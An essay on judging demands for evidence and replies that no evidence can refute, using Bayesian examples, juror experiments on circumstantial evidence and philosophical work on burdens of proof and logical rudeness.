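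The value of d depends mostly on how hard someone has looked. Suppose a neighbour's doorbell camera covers the door of the flat and catches nine visitors out of ten. Until someone checks the footage, Ruth's lack of a recording means very little. If the neighbour checks and finds no sign of the landlord, d is 0.9, and Ruth and Tom should both divide their odds by ten. After the window and the neighbour's report about the landlord's car, Ruth's odds were 100 to 1 and Tom's were 100 to 19. Dividing by ten exactly cancels the effect of the report about the car and leaves them at 10 to 1 and 10 to 19, which are credences of 0.91 and 0.34.

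The missing recording would not help Tom's story about the former tenant, however. The camera would have caught a former tenant just as often as Ruth's suspect, the landlord, so if it recorded nobody, that counts equally against both explanations. Only the explanation that nobody came in and the window stood open all week becomes more likely.

People can also easily count the same absence many times. If a hundred proofs were missing for independent reasons, each with a d of 0.02, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 0.13, enough to lower a credence of 0.5 to 0.12. But when a creationist lists a hundred species that nobody has filmed evolving, the lack of time cameras explains all of the absences, so they aren't independent.

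Some people even demand evidence that should not exist if the claim is true. Creationists sometimes ask to see a dog give birth to a cat. The theory of evolution implies that this doesn't happen, and a biologist who saw it would have to doubt the theory. It would be fairer to test something the theory predicts. For instance, if species descend from common ancestors, those with similar anatomy should usually have similar proteins. Human haemoglobin should therefore be closer to a panda's than to a copperhead snake's, which anyone can check by comparing the protein sequences.

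### Isolated demands for rigor

Tom asks Ruth for a recording but asks nothing similar of himself. In Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander calls it an isolated demand for rigor when someone applies a strict standard only where it suits them. He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so these are not the cows they bought. But after depositing money in a bank, he expects the banker to recognize him the next day as the same man. If he applied his doctrine consistently, he could not own anything either.

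His second example shows how hard this can be to notice. A government official called the Science Czar reviews research on the minimum wage. One team finds that it helps the economy, with a result that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time. The official asks for 1 percent. When the team meets that standard, the official points out that the study shows only a correlation and asks for a randomized experiment. The team runs one on whole countries, and the official worries that other teams ran similar experiments and never published them. Alexander thinks each objection is reasonable. But when someone reports that six restaurants in Ohio did slightly worse under a minimum wage, a difference that could easily be chance, the official declares the question settled.

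Nobody could have detected the bias from the first three objections, because it becomes visible only when a study comes out the other way. This fits the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's remark that people ask whether they can believe a welcome claim but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Alexander therefore suggests checking whether a person would apply the same argument to everything else. He doesn't object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as hard on other research.

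The check needs care because people can have good reasons for treating two claims differently. Physicists were right to examine the timing of the faster-than-light neutrinos more closely than they would an ordinary measurement. Tom started at odds of 1 to 19, so he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 before he thinks the landlord's visit is as likely as not. Ruth already thought it was as likely as not before she saw the window. A higher standard is fair when it comes from a lower prior and the person can say what supports that prior.

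Alexander also describes people who get excited about a new study in which some supplement cures cancer. When told that twenty earlier studies found no effect, they answer that the earlier researchers may have been biased or assigned patients to groups badly. That is possible, but the new study may have the same faults. Another warning sign is a demand that grows whenever someone meets it. A critic of a new drug might ask for a larger trial, then dispute its statistics, and finally ask what "cure" means. The last question would count equally against every drug in use. Such objections can also hurt the critic's own side. A reader who notices that half the case against an alternative treatment would also apply to ordinary medicine may start to distrust the other half, even if it includes the good objection that nobody has shown the treatment works.

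### Who has to prove it

Tom may reply that he doesn't need a recording because Ruth made the claim, so the burden of proof is on her. Whately held that some claims start with an advantage, called a presumption, and stand until someone gives a sufficient reason against them. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) reviews the theories that followed his and treats a presumption as a status that shifts the burden of proof in a dialogue.

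But *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* distinguishes two kinds of burden of proof. An attitudinal burden is a requirement to have enough evidence for what one believes, and a dialectical burden is a requirement to provide that evidence at a given point in a discussion. Someone who mentions that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to defend the remark, while someone who denies it has to explain why, so the second person has the heavier dialectical burden. That doesn't mean the first person may believe dinosaurs are extinct without any evidence.

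The distinction helps with a dispute among philosophers. Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury argued in 2008 that burdens of proof are rarely uneven when people only want to find the truth, because everyone should then match their confidence to the evidence. Most other writers think uneven burdens are common. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* agrees with Dare and Kingsbury about attitudinal burdens and with the majority about dialectical ones, since a discussion could not progress if people had to defend every obvious remark.

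Tom can therefore fairly expect Ruth to give her argument first, and then he should answer it. His belief that the landlord stayed away needs evidence as much as her belief does. The ten years of phone calls give him some evidence. Without them, he could still decline to believe Ruth, but he would have no grounds for believing the opposite.

People who talk about the burden of proof often have a courtroom in mind. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) takes an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in a property, and B opposes it. M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable. If M stays in doubt, B wins without saying anything, so A bears what Wigmore calls the risk of nonpersuasion. Lawyers distinguish this burden, which stays with one side throughout a trial, from the burden of producing evidence on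 a particular issue, which can shift between the sides.

In Wigmore's example the burden falls on A because M must either act or not act, and not acting is the default. Beliefs have no such default. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) point out in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* that the law has to reach practical decisions, whereas people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and it may not matter whether the result passes any threshold. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the comparison with law, arguing that the two settings share an underlying structure. That may be true of how people take turns in an argument, but Hahn and Oaksford seem right about belief, because under Bayes' rule neither side wins by default. Tom's prior of 0.05 already includes his initial advantage, so if he also insists that his view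 stands until Ruth proves him wrong, he is counting that advantage twice.

The lawyer's version also has safeguards that Tom's lacks. Richard Gaskins criticized the way American courts use burdens of proof because he thought it encouraged people to argue "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Ronald Allen, a scholar of evidence law, replied that courts need some way to decide under uncertainty, and that everyone in a trial knows the standard of proof in advance. Tom chose his standard after hearing Ruth's argument.

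### The Blue Bus experiments

In experiments, people hesitate to act on indirect evidence even when they have nothing at stake, so Tom's liking for the landlord may not be the only reason he asks for a recording.

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells published a series of experiments with mock jurors. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010), an undergraduate thesis that reused his materials, describes the case. A bus swerves and kills Mrs Prob's dog. She is colour-blind and can't say what colour the bus was, but only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road, and she sues the Blue Bus Company. Some jurors read that the company runs 80 percent of the buses there. Others read that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that the attendant's entries were correct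 80 percent of the time.

Both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80 percent on average. In a civil case, anything above 50 percent should be enough. Yet only 8.2 percent of the jurors who read about the traffic found the company liable, compared with 67.1 percent of those who read about the attendant. Psychologists call this gap between probability and verdict the Wells effect.

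Wells used evidence from the accident itself to test whether jurors had ignored the traffic figures because those figures weren't about the particular bus that hit the dog. In one version, an investigator took prints of the tyre tracks and found that they matched 80 percent of the Blue Bus Company's buses and 20 percent of the Grey Bus Company's. In another, the investigator used a matching technique that was right 80 percent of the time, and testified to believing that a blue bus was responsible. In both versions, jurors again put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80 percent, but they tended to find the company liable only in the second. If the two companies have the same number of buses on the road, the tracks have a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the opinion of an expert who is right 80 percent of the time.

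Wells proposed that jurors use evidence only if their conclusion about what happened would also settle whether the evidence is true. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's log must be wrong, but the traffic figures remain correct. According to Tripp, later experiments by Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) refuted this explanation. They also ruled out a simple preference for human witnesses, because jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion just as readily. The best-supported explanation was that jurors avoid a verdict of liability when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent. In one experiment, a witness admitted under cross-examination that a grey bus could have caused the accident. Jurors who found this alternative easier to imagine held the company liable less often, although their probability estimates stayed the same. However, ease of imagining explained only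 part of the effect.

*The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence* (Heller, 2006) extends this explanation to criminal trials. Jurors tend to undervalue circumstantial evidence, such as DNA and fingerprints, and overvalue direct evidence, such as eyewitness testimony and confessions, although statistics on false convictions suggest that circumstantial evidence is normally more reliable. Heller argues that circumstantial evidence usually makes it easier to imagine a story in which the defendant is innocent. Tom already has such a story, about a former tenant with an old key, and how easily he can picture it may affect him more than how probable it is.

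However, the Blue Bus cases change several things at once. The weak evidence is statistical as well as indirect, and jurors in real trials may also think indirect evidence is less probable or less able to rule out other explanations. Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) controlled for these factors in four experiments, reported in *Seeing is Believing*, and people were still less willing to impose liability based on indirect evidence. The researchers concluded that people have a deep-seated bias against basing liability on inferences, which they named the anti-inference bias.

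Zamir, Harlev and Ritov (2016) followed this with seven more experiments in *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence*. The bias was significantly smaller when people decided whether to grant a benefit than when they decided whether to impose liability. It did not vary with the severity of the penalty, and simple attempts to correct it failed. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from people's sense of what is right and less from their view of what is true, and that people are at least partly aware of it.

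In her own experiment, Tripp asked 152 psychology students to judge the case while remembering a sequence of either two or seven colours. Remembering seven should interfere with slow, deliberate thinking. Her results gave some tentative support to the idea that people reach their verdicts by deliberate thinking, though she said that further studies were needed. If that is right, the reluctance is not just a careless reaction.

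### From verdicts to beliefs

These results are mostly about liability and apply only partly to belief. The jurors in Wells's experiments believed that a blue bus had probably killed the dog, but they would not make the company pay. They could have had good reasons for this that did not make the bus any less likely to be blue. A court that relied on traffic figures would make the Blue Bus Company pay for every accident with an unidentified bus, including those that the Grey Bus Company caused, and the Grey Bus Company would have less reason to drive carefully. In further Blue Bus experiments that Hal Arkes and two colleagues published in 2012, jurors who ruled for the company tended to agree that it is unfair to blame it on the basis of what is merely likely.

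The smaller bias for benefits points the same way. Someone who simply distrusted inferences should distrust them just as much when handing out money.

However, the written cases gave jurors the figure of 80 percent, and they may have simply repeated it. In ordinary arguments nobody supplies the number, so a dislike of inference could lower people's confidence in a conclusion without anyone noticing. Heller accepts that jurors sometimes underestimate the strength of indirect evidence. Arkes and his colleagues also found an effect on belief itself. Evidence that the Grey Bus Company was not responsible raised jurors' estimates of the probability that the Blue Bus Company was responsible less than equally strong evidence against Blue Bus did, although with only two companies, ruling out one implicates the other. Ruth's argument is of the less persuasive kind, because it only eliminates the other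 people with keys and includes nothing about the landlord's movements.

Saying that the landlord came in without asking also accuses him of wrongdoing, so Tom may want the level of proof a trial would require. Ruth could find out by asking Tom how likely he thinks the visit was, and then what evidence he would need before confronting the landlord. Tom could consistently answer that the visit is 84 percent likely and that he wants a recording before he says anything.

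### What tests can catch

Asking for direct evidence is reasonable, especially when the argument is long. Doubts about premises add up, so slight overconfidence in each one can make the whole argument seem much stronger than it is. If an arguer gives each of ten independent premises a probability of 0.95 but the correct figure is 0.85, the chance that all ten are true is about 0.20 rather than 0.60. A listener often can't tell which figure is right, because the argument sounds the same either way. The argument may also depend on a premise that neither of them has noticed. Testing the conclusion can reveal an error anywhere in the argument without anyone having to find the faulty step.

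Direct evidence can also be much stronger than the argument. Suppose a test gives a positive result 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 5 percent of the time when it is false. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 18. In the model of the two listeners, an argument with ten premises, each with probability 0.95, had a ratio of about 2.5.

One reader of Slate Star Codex defended tests in a comment on Alexander's essay. A perfect reasoner would give a result that scientists already have as much weight as one they are about to get. But people find it much easier to fit their theory to a known result than to predict a new one, and they sometimes read their instruments as showing what they expect. Scientists ask for predictions and repeated experiments to catch these errors. Tom could make the same point about Ruth, who thought of the landlord before she counted the keys.

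A test is less useful when its result can only come after the decision. Yudkowsky discusses cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Some people say they will sign up when someone has revived a frozen patient. Yudkowsky repeats a friend's comparison of them to a passenger who won't board a plane until it has arrived at its destination. The purpose of freezing is to preserve patients until the technology to revive them exists, so a revival can't come first. He also considers the demand logically rude, because it ignores the work advocates have done to provide the evidence they can get. The plane comparison leaves out that passengers board because many other planes have landed safely, while nobody has ever revived a cryonics patient. Advocates can't be faulted for lacking proof that is unobtainable, but a listener may still find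 the remaining evidence weak.

The same disagreement appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. In 2026 a Finnish critic objected that people who expect AI to match human abilities soon and endanger humanity rely on stories, home-made forecasting models and progress in narrow tasks. The critic compared the models to railway budgets in which politicians adjust the assumptions until the figures support the decision they want, and asked for results that survive outside scrutiny and replication before governments take drastic measures aimed at AI. Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of AI, had argued in 2010 that it makes no sense to wait until a machine has general human abilities before agreeing that its safety is worth working on. The International AI Safety Report, which the critic quotes and rejects, warns that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but that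 waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The critic's demand is fairer than the one Yudkowsky attacked, because outsiders can examine a forecasting model today. It is less convincing as a general rule for action, since some measures are worth taking on weak evidence, and the critic does accept cheap preparations as part of a country's general emergency planning.

An action needs more evidence when acting on a mistaken belief would do more harm. If a new lock costs 80 pounds and would prevent a theft of 2,000 pounds, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that theft is above 4 percent. Tom might reasonably buy the lock on a suspicion and still want a recording before he accuses anyone.

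### A test for the request itself

An arguer can find out whether a request for proof is fair by asking the opponent two questions before anyone looks for it. If the claim is true, how likely is it that we would find this proof? What will you believe if we find it, and what will you believe if we don't?

The two answers have to be consistent. If the opponent thinks the proof would probably turn up if the claim were true, then its absence should lower their credence a good deal, and the arguer should accept this. If they admit that it would almost certainly not turn up whether or not the claim is true, then its absence should change almost nothing, and they still have to weigh the evidence that exists. A request is evasive when the opponent knows that nobody could produce the proof but treats its absence as a reason to dismiss all the other evidence. The opponent should also be willing to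 answer both questions about their own explanation.

Sometimes the opponent could get the evidence more easily than the arguer. For example, a programmer may refuse to write automated checks for their code until someone publishes studies proving that such checks always save time. They could try writing checks for their own project for a month, and if they won't, they probably aren't very curious about whether the checks save time.

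Even an unfair demand for evidence can be worth discussing, because it shows the arguer what the opponent thinks the claim predicts. If someone demands to see a dog give birth to a cat, a biologist can explain why evolution doesn't predict that and suggest comparing the proteins of different species instead.

If Tom asks Ruth to get the neighbour's doorbell footage, his request is fair. The camera would probably have recorded the landlord if he had come to the door, so whether or not he appears should affect what both of them believe. If no camera covers the door and Tom still won't consider the lock, the window or the car without a recording, he is evading her argument. He should also say what he would accept as proof before he watches any footage, because he will find it easier to doubt the date stamp once he has seen the landlord in it.

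## Replies that no evidence can count against

Suppose the neighbour checks the doorbell camera and finds a recording of the landlord walking up to the flat on the Wednesday with a key in his hand. Tom asked for a recording, so he now has to admit that Ruth was probably right. The landlord's sister, Clare, says that somebody forged it to get her brother into trouble. If the neighbour insists that nobody has touched the file, she says the neighbour helped with the forgery, and if an expert finds no sign of editing, she says the forger was very skilled.

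Clare's reply is unfalsifiable, meaning it is compatible with any evidence the arguer could bring. Clare can't name anything that would be persuasive, whereas someone who demands a particular proof has named something that would be, even if nobody can obtain it.

### False, vague and unfalsifiable replies

Tom's suggestion that a former tenant kept a key may well be false, but Ruth can check it by asking the letting agent which tenants returned their keys. False replies are often the easiest to answer, because evidence can show that they are false.

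Vague replies are harder to test. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011), a dissertation on pseudoscience, describes horoscopes whose predictions allow one specific reading and several loose ones. If the specific reading matches something that happened, people take it to be what the astrologer meant. If it doesn't, they can fall back on a loose one. An arguer can still ask what a vague reply means, and can test it if the opponent answers and sticks to the answer. Clare's reply isn't vague, since everyone understands what a forged recording is.

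An unfalsifiable reply is hardest to distinguish from an ordinary auxiliary assumption, which is a background claim needed to derive a prediction from a theory. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observations. *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* explains that a successful prediction doesn't prove a theory, because something else may have produced the same result, but a failed prediction refutes it by modus tollens. Popper thought that a scientist who adds an assumption just to escape the refutation saves the theory but lowers its scientific status.

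But no theory predicts anything by itself. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine are usually credited with pointing out that scientists test a theory together with assumptions about their instruments and about everything else that might affect the result. When a prediction fails, they have to choose which of these to give up, just as Tom had to choose a premise.

In the nineteenth century, Newton's theory, applied to the known planets, gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and proposed another planet, Neptune, which observers then found. When Mercury's orbit also came out wrong, astronomers proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and according to Boudry the proposal failed mainly because nobody could explain why such a planet should be invisible from Earth. Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. The Vulcan proposal was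 false, but it was a respectable reply to the evidence because astronomers could test it by looking where the planet should have been.

Imre Lakatos, who revised Popper's account, accepted that every research programme has a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around its central claims. He called a programme degenerating when changes to the belt only protect those claims and lead to nothing new. That judgement can take a long time, and an assumption that nobody can test today may still be a good one. Wolfgang Pauli, for example, proposed the neutrino in 1930 to save the conservation of energy, and physicists did not detect one until 1956.

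Boudry looks for the fault in how people use an assumption. A bad excuse has no constraints, so it could explain away any failure. People also apply it unevenly. An astrologer whose prediction from a birth date fails may say that the stars at the moment of conception matter too, but won't mention conception when the prediction succeeds. The magician James Randi met a water diviner who left his misses out of his score. The diviner said that his powers obviously weren't working when he missed, and that he counted only the times when he was divining, not guessing.

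By this standard, Ruth could have made a fair excuse of her own. If the camera had recorded nobody, she might have said that the landlord came in through the back yard. This would protect her belief, but it would also commit her to there being a way in from the yard, which Tom could check.

A claim can also become unfalsifiable by small steps. The best-known illustration is a parable that Antony Flew adapted from John Wisdom in "Theology and Falsification" (1950). Two explorers find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds grow. One says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he says the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the wire and the dogs never bark, so he says the gardener is also intangible and has no scent. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no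 gardener at all. Flew thought that believers often qualify religious claims in this way until no evidence could count against them.

The believer's first qualification was reasonable enough, since dogs can smell a man they can't see. But he gave up a little of his claim with each qualification and never said so.

Basil Mitchell replied to Flew with a parable about a member of a wartime resistance who meets a stranger and comes to trust him completely. The stranger says he is on the resistance's side, but he sometimes appears in the uniform of the occupying police. The resistance member admits that this counts against the stranger but goes on trusting him. Mitchell thought believers treat suffering the same way, as real but not decisive evidence against God's love. He conceded that nobody can say in advance how much contrary evidence would make continued trust silly. Probability theory can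 at least show what that amount depends on.

### What a protective hypothesis costs

*When Rituals Fail* discusses a proposal by the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman that explaining away contrary evidence can be rational for someone whose belief is strong enough. When a rainmaking ritual brings no rain, for example, the community may blame a person who has broken a taboo and keep believing in the ritual. Clare's appeal to a forger is the same kind of protective hypothesis.

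Suppose that before the recording turned up, Clare had a credence of 0.8 that her brother had stayed away from the flat. If he went, the camera had a 0.9 chance of catching him. If he stayed away, she gave a credence of 0.05 to a forger being out to frame him, in which case a recording that seemed to show him was certain. If he stayed away and there was no forger, the chance of such a recording was 0.01, since it would take a lookalike or a wrong date stamp.

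| | Credence before | Chance of the recording | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He went to the flat | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| He stayed away, no forger | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.0076 |
| He stayed away, forger | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.2276, and the two rows in which Clare's brother stayed away make up 0.0476 of that. Her credence that he stayed away should therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.21. Without the possibility of a forger, it would have fallen to 0.04. If he did stay away, she should now be 84 percent sure that somebody framed him.

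Then a shop across the road produces a second recording, with the same probabilities. It lowers her credence in her brother's innocence only to 0.20, because nearly all of the remaining chance that he is innocent now involves a forger, who would have faked the shop's recording too. Further recordings raise her credence. A forger always produces a recording, whereas a camera misses a real visitor one time in ten, so each new recording is slightly more probable if there is a forger. After ten recordings in total her credence is 0.36, and after sixteen it passes one half.

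No sensible person would take the calculation that far, because a forger who can tamper with sixteen cameras is much less likely than one who can tamper with a single camera. If every recording needed a separate forger, each with an independent credence of 0.05, two recordings would lower Clare's credence to 0.02. A single plot that explains away all the evidence protects a belief far better than a new excuse for each piece, so the believer should be correspondingly more reluctant to assume it at the start.

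Suppose Clare starts with a credence of 0.9 in the forger. The first recording then leaves her unchanged at 0.80. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, so any mistake must be in the 0.9. She might have good grounds for it if a former business partner had been sending the police faked evidence about her brother for months. But if she thought of the forger only after seeing the recording, she has used the recording to choose her prior and then claimed she expected the recording.

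If no evidence can count against a belief, none can support it either. A recording that showed nobody could have raised Clare's credence in her brother's innocence from 0.80 to 0.97 if she had given the forger 0.05. With the forger at 0.9, her credence would have stayed at 0.80. She expected a forgery if he was innocent, so an empty recording would have been just as unlikely if he was innocent as if he was guilty.

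### Explaining the critic

Clare may talk about Ruth instead of the recording. She may say that Ruth has never trusted the landlord, wants a reason to stop paying rent, and would of course say that he let himself in.

In a 1940s essay, C. S. Lewis named this move Bulverism after an imaginary thinker, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer that he said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anyone, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain how they became so silly. Lewis objected that one has to show that people are wrong before explaining how they came to be wrong.

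An opponent's motives do matter when a claim rests on the opponent's word. Ruth says that they shut the window before going away, and if nobody else can confirm it, her dislike of the landlord is a reason for caution. Her dislike has no bearing on how many keys there are, which Clare can check for herself. Ruth could dismiss Clare's arguments by citing her motives just as easily, since Clare is the landlord's sister.

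Peter Suber's *Logical rudeness* (1987) treats this as one case of a broader fault, in which a person's own theory excuses them from answering critics. Pw201's article *Logical Rudeness*, on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Suber's list of types. The main type is applying a theory of error or insanity to people who disagree, and another is treating criticism as "behavior to be explained rather than answered."

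Sigmund Freud gave a famous example of such a reply. Psychoanalysis holds that people repress certain wishes and resist becoming aware of them. Freud wrote that its critics have such repressions too, so the theory is bound to arouse resistance in them, and this resistance is easily disguised as intellectual disagreement. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, wrote in a policy letter that everyone who had ever attacked the organization was hiding crimes.

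Following a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman, Boudry uses such cases to distinguish immunizing strategies from epistemic defence mechanisms. An immunizing strategy is an argument that people bring in from outside to protect a belief system, while an epistemic defence mechanism is a part of the system that has the same effect. Nothing in astrology requires vague predictions, so vagueness is an immunizing strategy. Freud's talk of resistance follows from his theory of the mind, so it is an epistemic defence mechanism. The distinction is not sharp. Parapsychologists who could not repeat their results suggested that psychic powers avoid detection, and some of them now regard this elusiveness as one of the field's main findings.

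The distinction matters to an arguer because someone who relies on a defence mechanism may not be dodging the objection. A sincere Freudian who attributes an objection to repression is only drawing a conclusion from what they already believe.

The further claim that criticism confirms psychoanalysis holds only if criticism is more probable when the theory is true than when it is false. People would object to psychoanalysis if they were repressing something, but they would also object if it were wrong, and probably at least as often. The bare fact that people object therefore does not confirm the theory. A Freudian would have to show something more specific, such as that people with fewer repressions object less. Even that would be hard to interpret if the people who count as having fewer repressions are those who have been through analysis, because they may have accepted the theory along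 the way.

Believers in a conspiracy theory can take the same step when evidence is missing. The historian David Jacobs, who believes that aliens abduct people, explains that the evidence is thin because the aliens cloud their victims' memories and have lulled everyone else into disbelief. On this account, the aliens are also responsible for a skeptic's doubts. Real conspirators do hide evidence, however, so the hypothesis of a cover-up is not absurd. How much credence it deserves depends on how many people would have to keep quiet and whether anything besides the missing evidence points to them. Even when a theory can explain away missing evidence, some of its believers do change their minds.

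### Warning the audience in advance

The landlord might have warned Tom months ago, "Sooner or later, Ruth will accuse me of something." When she does, Tom sees the landlord's prediction come true.

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) examines cases in which a speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that they will later meet evidence against it, suggesting that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already allowed for it. For example, the television host Bill O'Reilly told his audience in 2015 that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business. O'Reilly did not have to show that the recession was irrelevant. Begby thinks such warnings can lead an audience to discount later evidence, allowing a kind of manipulation he calls epistemic grooming. He also thinks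 they have honest uses, such as guiding people through evidence too complicated for them to assess.

More surprisingly, he also argues that a listener can rationally accept the warning. Anyone with good reason to accept a speaker's claim, he says, also has good reason to trust the speaker's view of the evidence as a whole, including the evidence against the claim. And evidence that a person already expects should change their beliefs less when it comes.

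Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that warning a listener that others will disagree is evidence against the speaker. If a stranger says that it is two o'clock but that other people will say four, the listener should trust the stranger less than if the stranger had just said two. A passer-by who later says four may have little further effect, but only because the listener has already taken the disagreement into account.

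Suppose a listener trusts Smith enough to have a credence of 0.9 in Smith's claim, and Jones is one third as likely to contradict the claim if it is true as if it is false. If Jones contradicts it without warning, the listener's odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a credence of 0.75. If Smith announces beforehand that Jones will disagree, and the listener believes the announcement, the credence should drop to 0.75 at once and stay there when Jones speaks. A listener who stays at 0.9 throughout has given Jones's testimony no weight.

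Thomas Kelly, who also criticized Begby, imagines two equally expert witnesses who each warn against the other, with a coin toss deciding which one the listener meets first. It would be irrational to side with a witness just because the listener met them first. Begby agrees about that case, but he holds that a warning can work when the listener has good reason to trust the person giving it and knows nothing about the person it is aimed at. Butzer answers that even then the listener has learned that somebody sincere and credible will disagree, and should allow for that, perhaps only slightly.

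Butzer seems right that predicting a criticism does nothing to answer it. But Begby's argument has some merit. If the listener was unsure whether Smith had ever heard Jones's reasons, learning that Smith has heard them and still disagrees is informative. A warning can also carry real information about the critic, such as that somebody is paying Jones. The landlord's warning to Tom contained no such information. He could have predicted Ruth's accusation just as easily if he was planning to let himself in, and he would have had more reason to mention it.

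### Moving from fact to value

People can also protect a belief by changing what it is about. Boudry describes how, when nobody saw Christ return in 1873 or 1874 as predicted, Jehovah's Witnesses said that he had returned as an invisible spirit. Yudkowsky's *Logical Rudeness*, which extends Suber's term to other ways of derailing an argument, gives the example of someone who begins by defending a God who answers prayers. Under pressure, this person talks about the impersonal beauty of the universe instead, without admitting the change.

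When people retreat from a factual claim in politics and religion, they often turn to a moral one. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) reported four experiments on this in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, with 575 participants in total according to Friesen, and at least a hundred in each experiment according to Fradera (2015), in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*.

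The first two experiments tested whether people hold a belief more strongly when they think that nobody can test it. In the first, religious participants read a statement from a conference on science and God, which said either that science might one day settle whether God exists or that it never could. Those who read that it never could reported stronger religious belief. In the second, American adults rated President Obama's performance. When the researchers told them that anyone could look up his record on matters such as job creation at any time, his opponents rated him less harshly and his supporters rated him less favorably, though the supporters' ratings changed less.

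The other two experiments tested whether people retreat to untestable reasons under threat. In one, religious participants read about the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, presented either as a threat to religion or as no threat. Those who read it as a threat gave relatively more weight to untestable reasons, such as the impossibility of living a moral life without God, and less to historical and archaeological evidence. In the other, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read data about how children of same-sex couples fare. Both groups tended to say that facts could decide the issue when the data favoured their side, and more often called it a matter of moral opinion when the data went against them.

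The fourth result is the most informative. Whether a question is factual or moral can't depend on how the data come out, so at least one of the groups must have misjudged it. The first result is harder to interpret, because a difference between two groups could mean that untestability strengthens belief, as Friesen describes it, or that testability weakens it, as Fradera does. The experiments were also fairly small, averaging about 144 people. Dividing them by political side and by the version they read would leave around 36 in each group, too few to measure a shift in opinion with any precision.

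People who stress a different reason are not always being evasive. A person may have believed in God for both moral and historical reasons all along, and would naturally mention the moral one when someone has just attacked the other. Friesen applies the findings to the American health care law of 2010, citing the journalist Jonathan Chait. Opponents had predicted that the law would not reduce the number of uninsured people and that premiums would soar. When the data suggested otherwise, they turned to objections of principle, such as that the government shouldn't spend other people's money on health insurance. Some of them must have held that principle from the start. If it was their main reason, they could have avoided the argument about premiums by saying so.

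Yudkowsky's rule of fair argument is that people should give their most important reason first, the one whose defeat would seriously weaken their position. He describes a conversation with someone who planned to build a machine with general human abilities within five years and was doing nothing to make it safe. The person's first reason was that all such machines are automatically ethical. When Yudkowsky seemed to be winning that argument, they said that making the machines safe was too hard anyway. When he made progress on that, they went back to the first reason. Evidence could count against either reason, but switching between them kept it from counting against the person's position.

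### What an arguer can still do

Suber warns, in Pw201's summary, that logical rudeness does not imply falsehood, and that dismissing opponents because they are rude is itself rude. A theory may imply that its critics are deluded and still be true. For example, some people can't move one arm after a stroke and don't realize it, a condition called anosognosia. When such a patient says that nothing is wrong, the doctor takes the denial as a symptom, which has the same form as Freud's answer to his critics. The doctor is right, and can show it without relying on the denial by asking the patient to lift the arm.

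An arguer can therefore ask what supports the theory apart from how people react to it. The protective hypothesis also usually has consequences that its author didn't think about. Defenders of homeopathy sometimes say that ordinary drug trials can't test it because each patient needs an individual remedy. But researchers can let a homeopath choose a remedy for each patient and then randomly give patients either that remedy or a placebo. Clare's forger would have needed access to the neighbour's camera and a reason to frame her brother, so Ruth can ask who could have had both. If Clare answers that it could be anybody, for any reason, her hypothesis becomes harder to refute, but she can no longer claim to know that it is likely.

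Clare, like Tom, should commit herself before anyone watches the footage. Few people would say in advance that a forgery is 90 percent likely. Scientists can take the same precaution. One theory in neuroscience holds that the brain works by Bayesian inference, and *The myth of the Bayesian brain* accuses the theory's supporters of adjusting the brain's supposed priors or approximations whenever the data don't fit. It proposes that researchers specify one form of inference and fix the priors before they collect the data.

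Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about whether to press an opponent to admit defeat openly. One had won many arguments by gradually wearing down the other person's position, but found that forcing an admission made them fight back and undid the progress. Another replied that people who never feel defeated drift back to their old view. Both were describing their own conversations, and they may both be right about different opponents.

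Suber also observes that these replies protect only the person who gives them. They leave the theory as open to refutation as before, and anyone else listening can see that. If Tom hears Clare explain away the doorbell camera and then the shop's camera, he can ask her what she would have said if both had been empty.

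## When it is reasonable to remain unconvinced by a good argument

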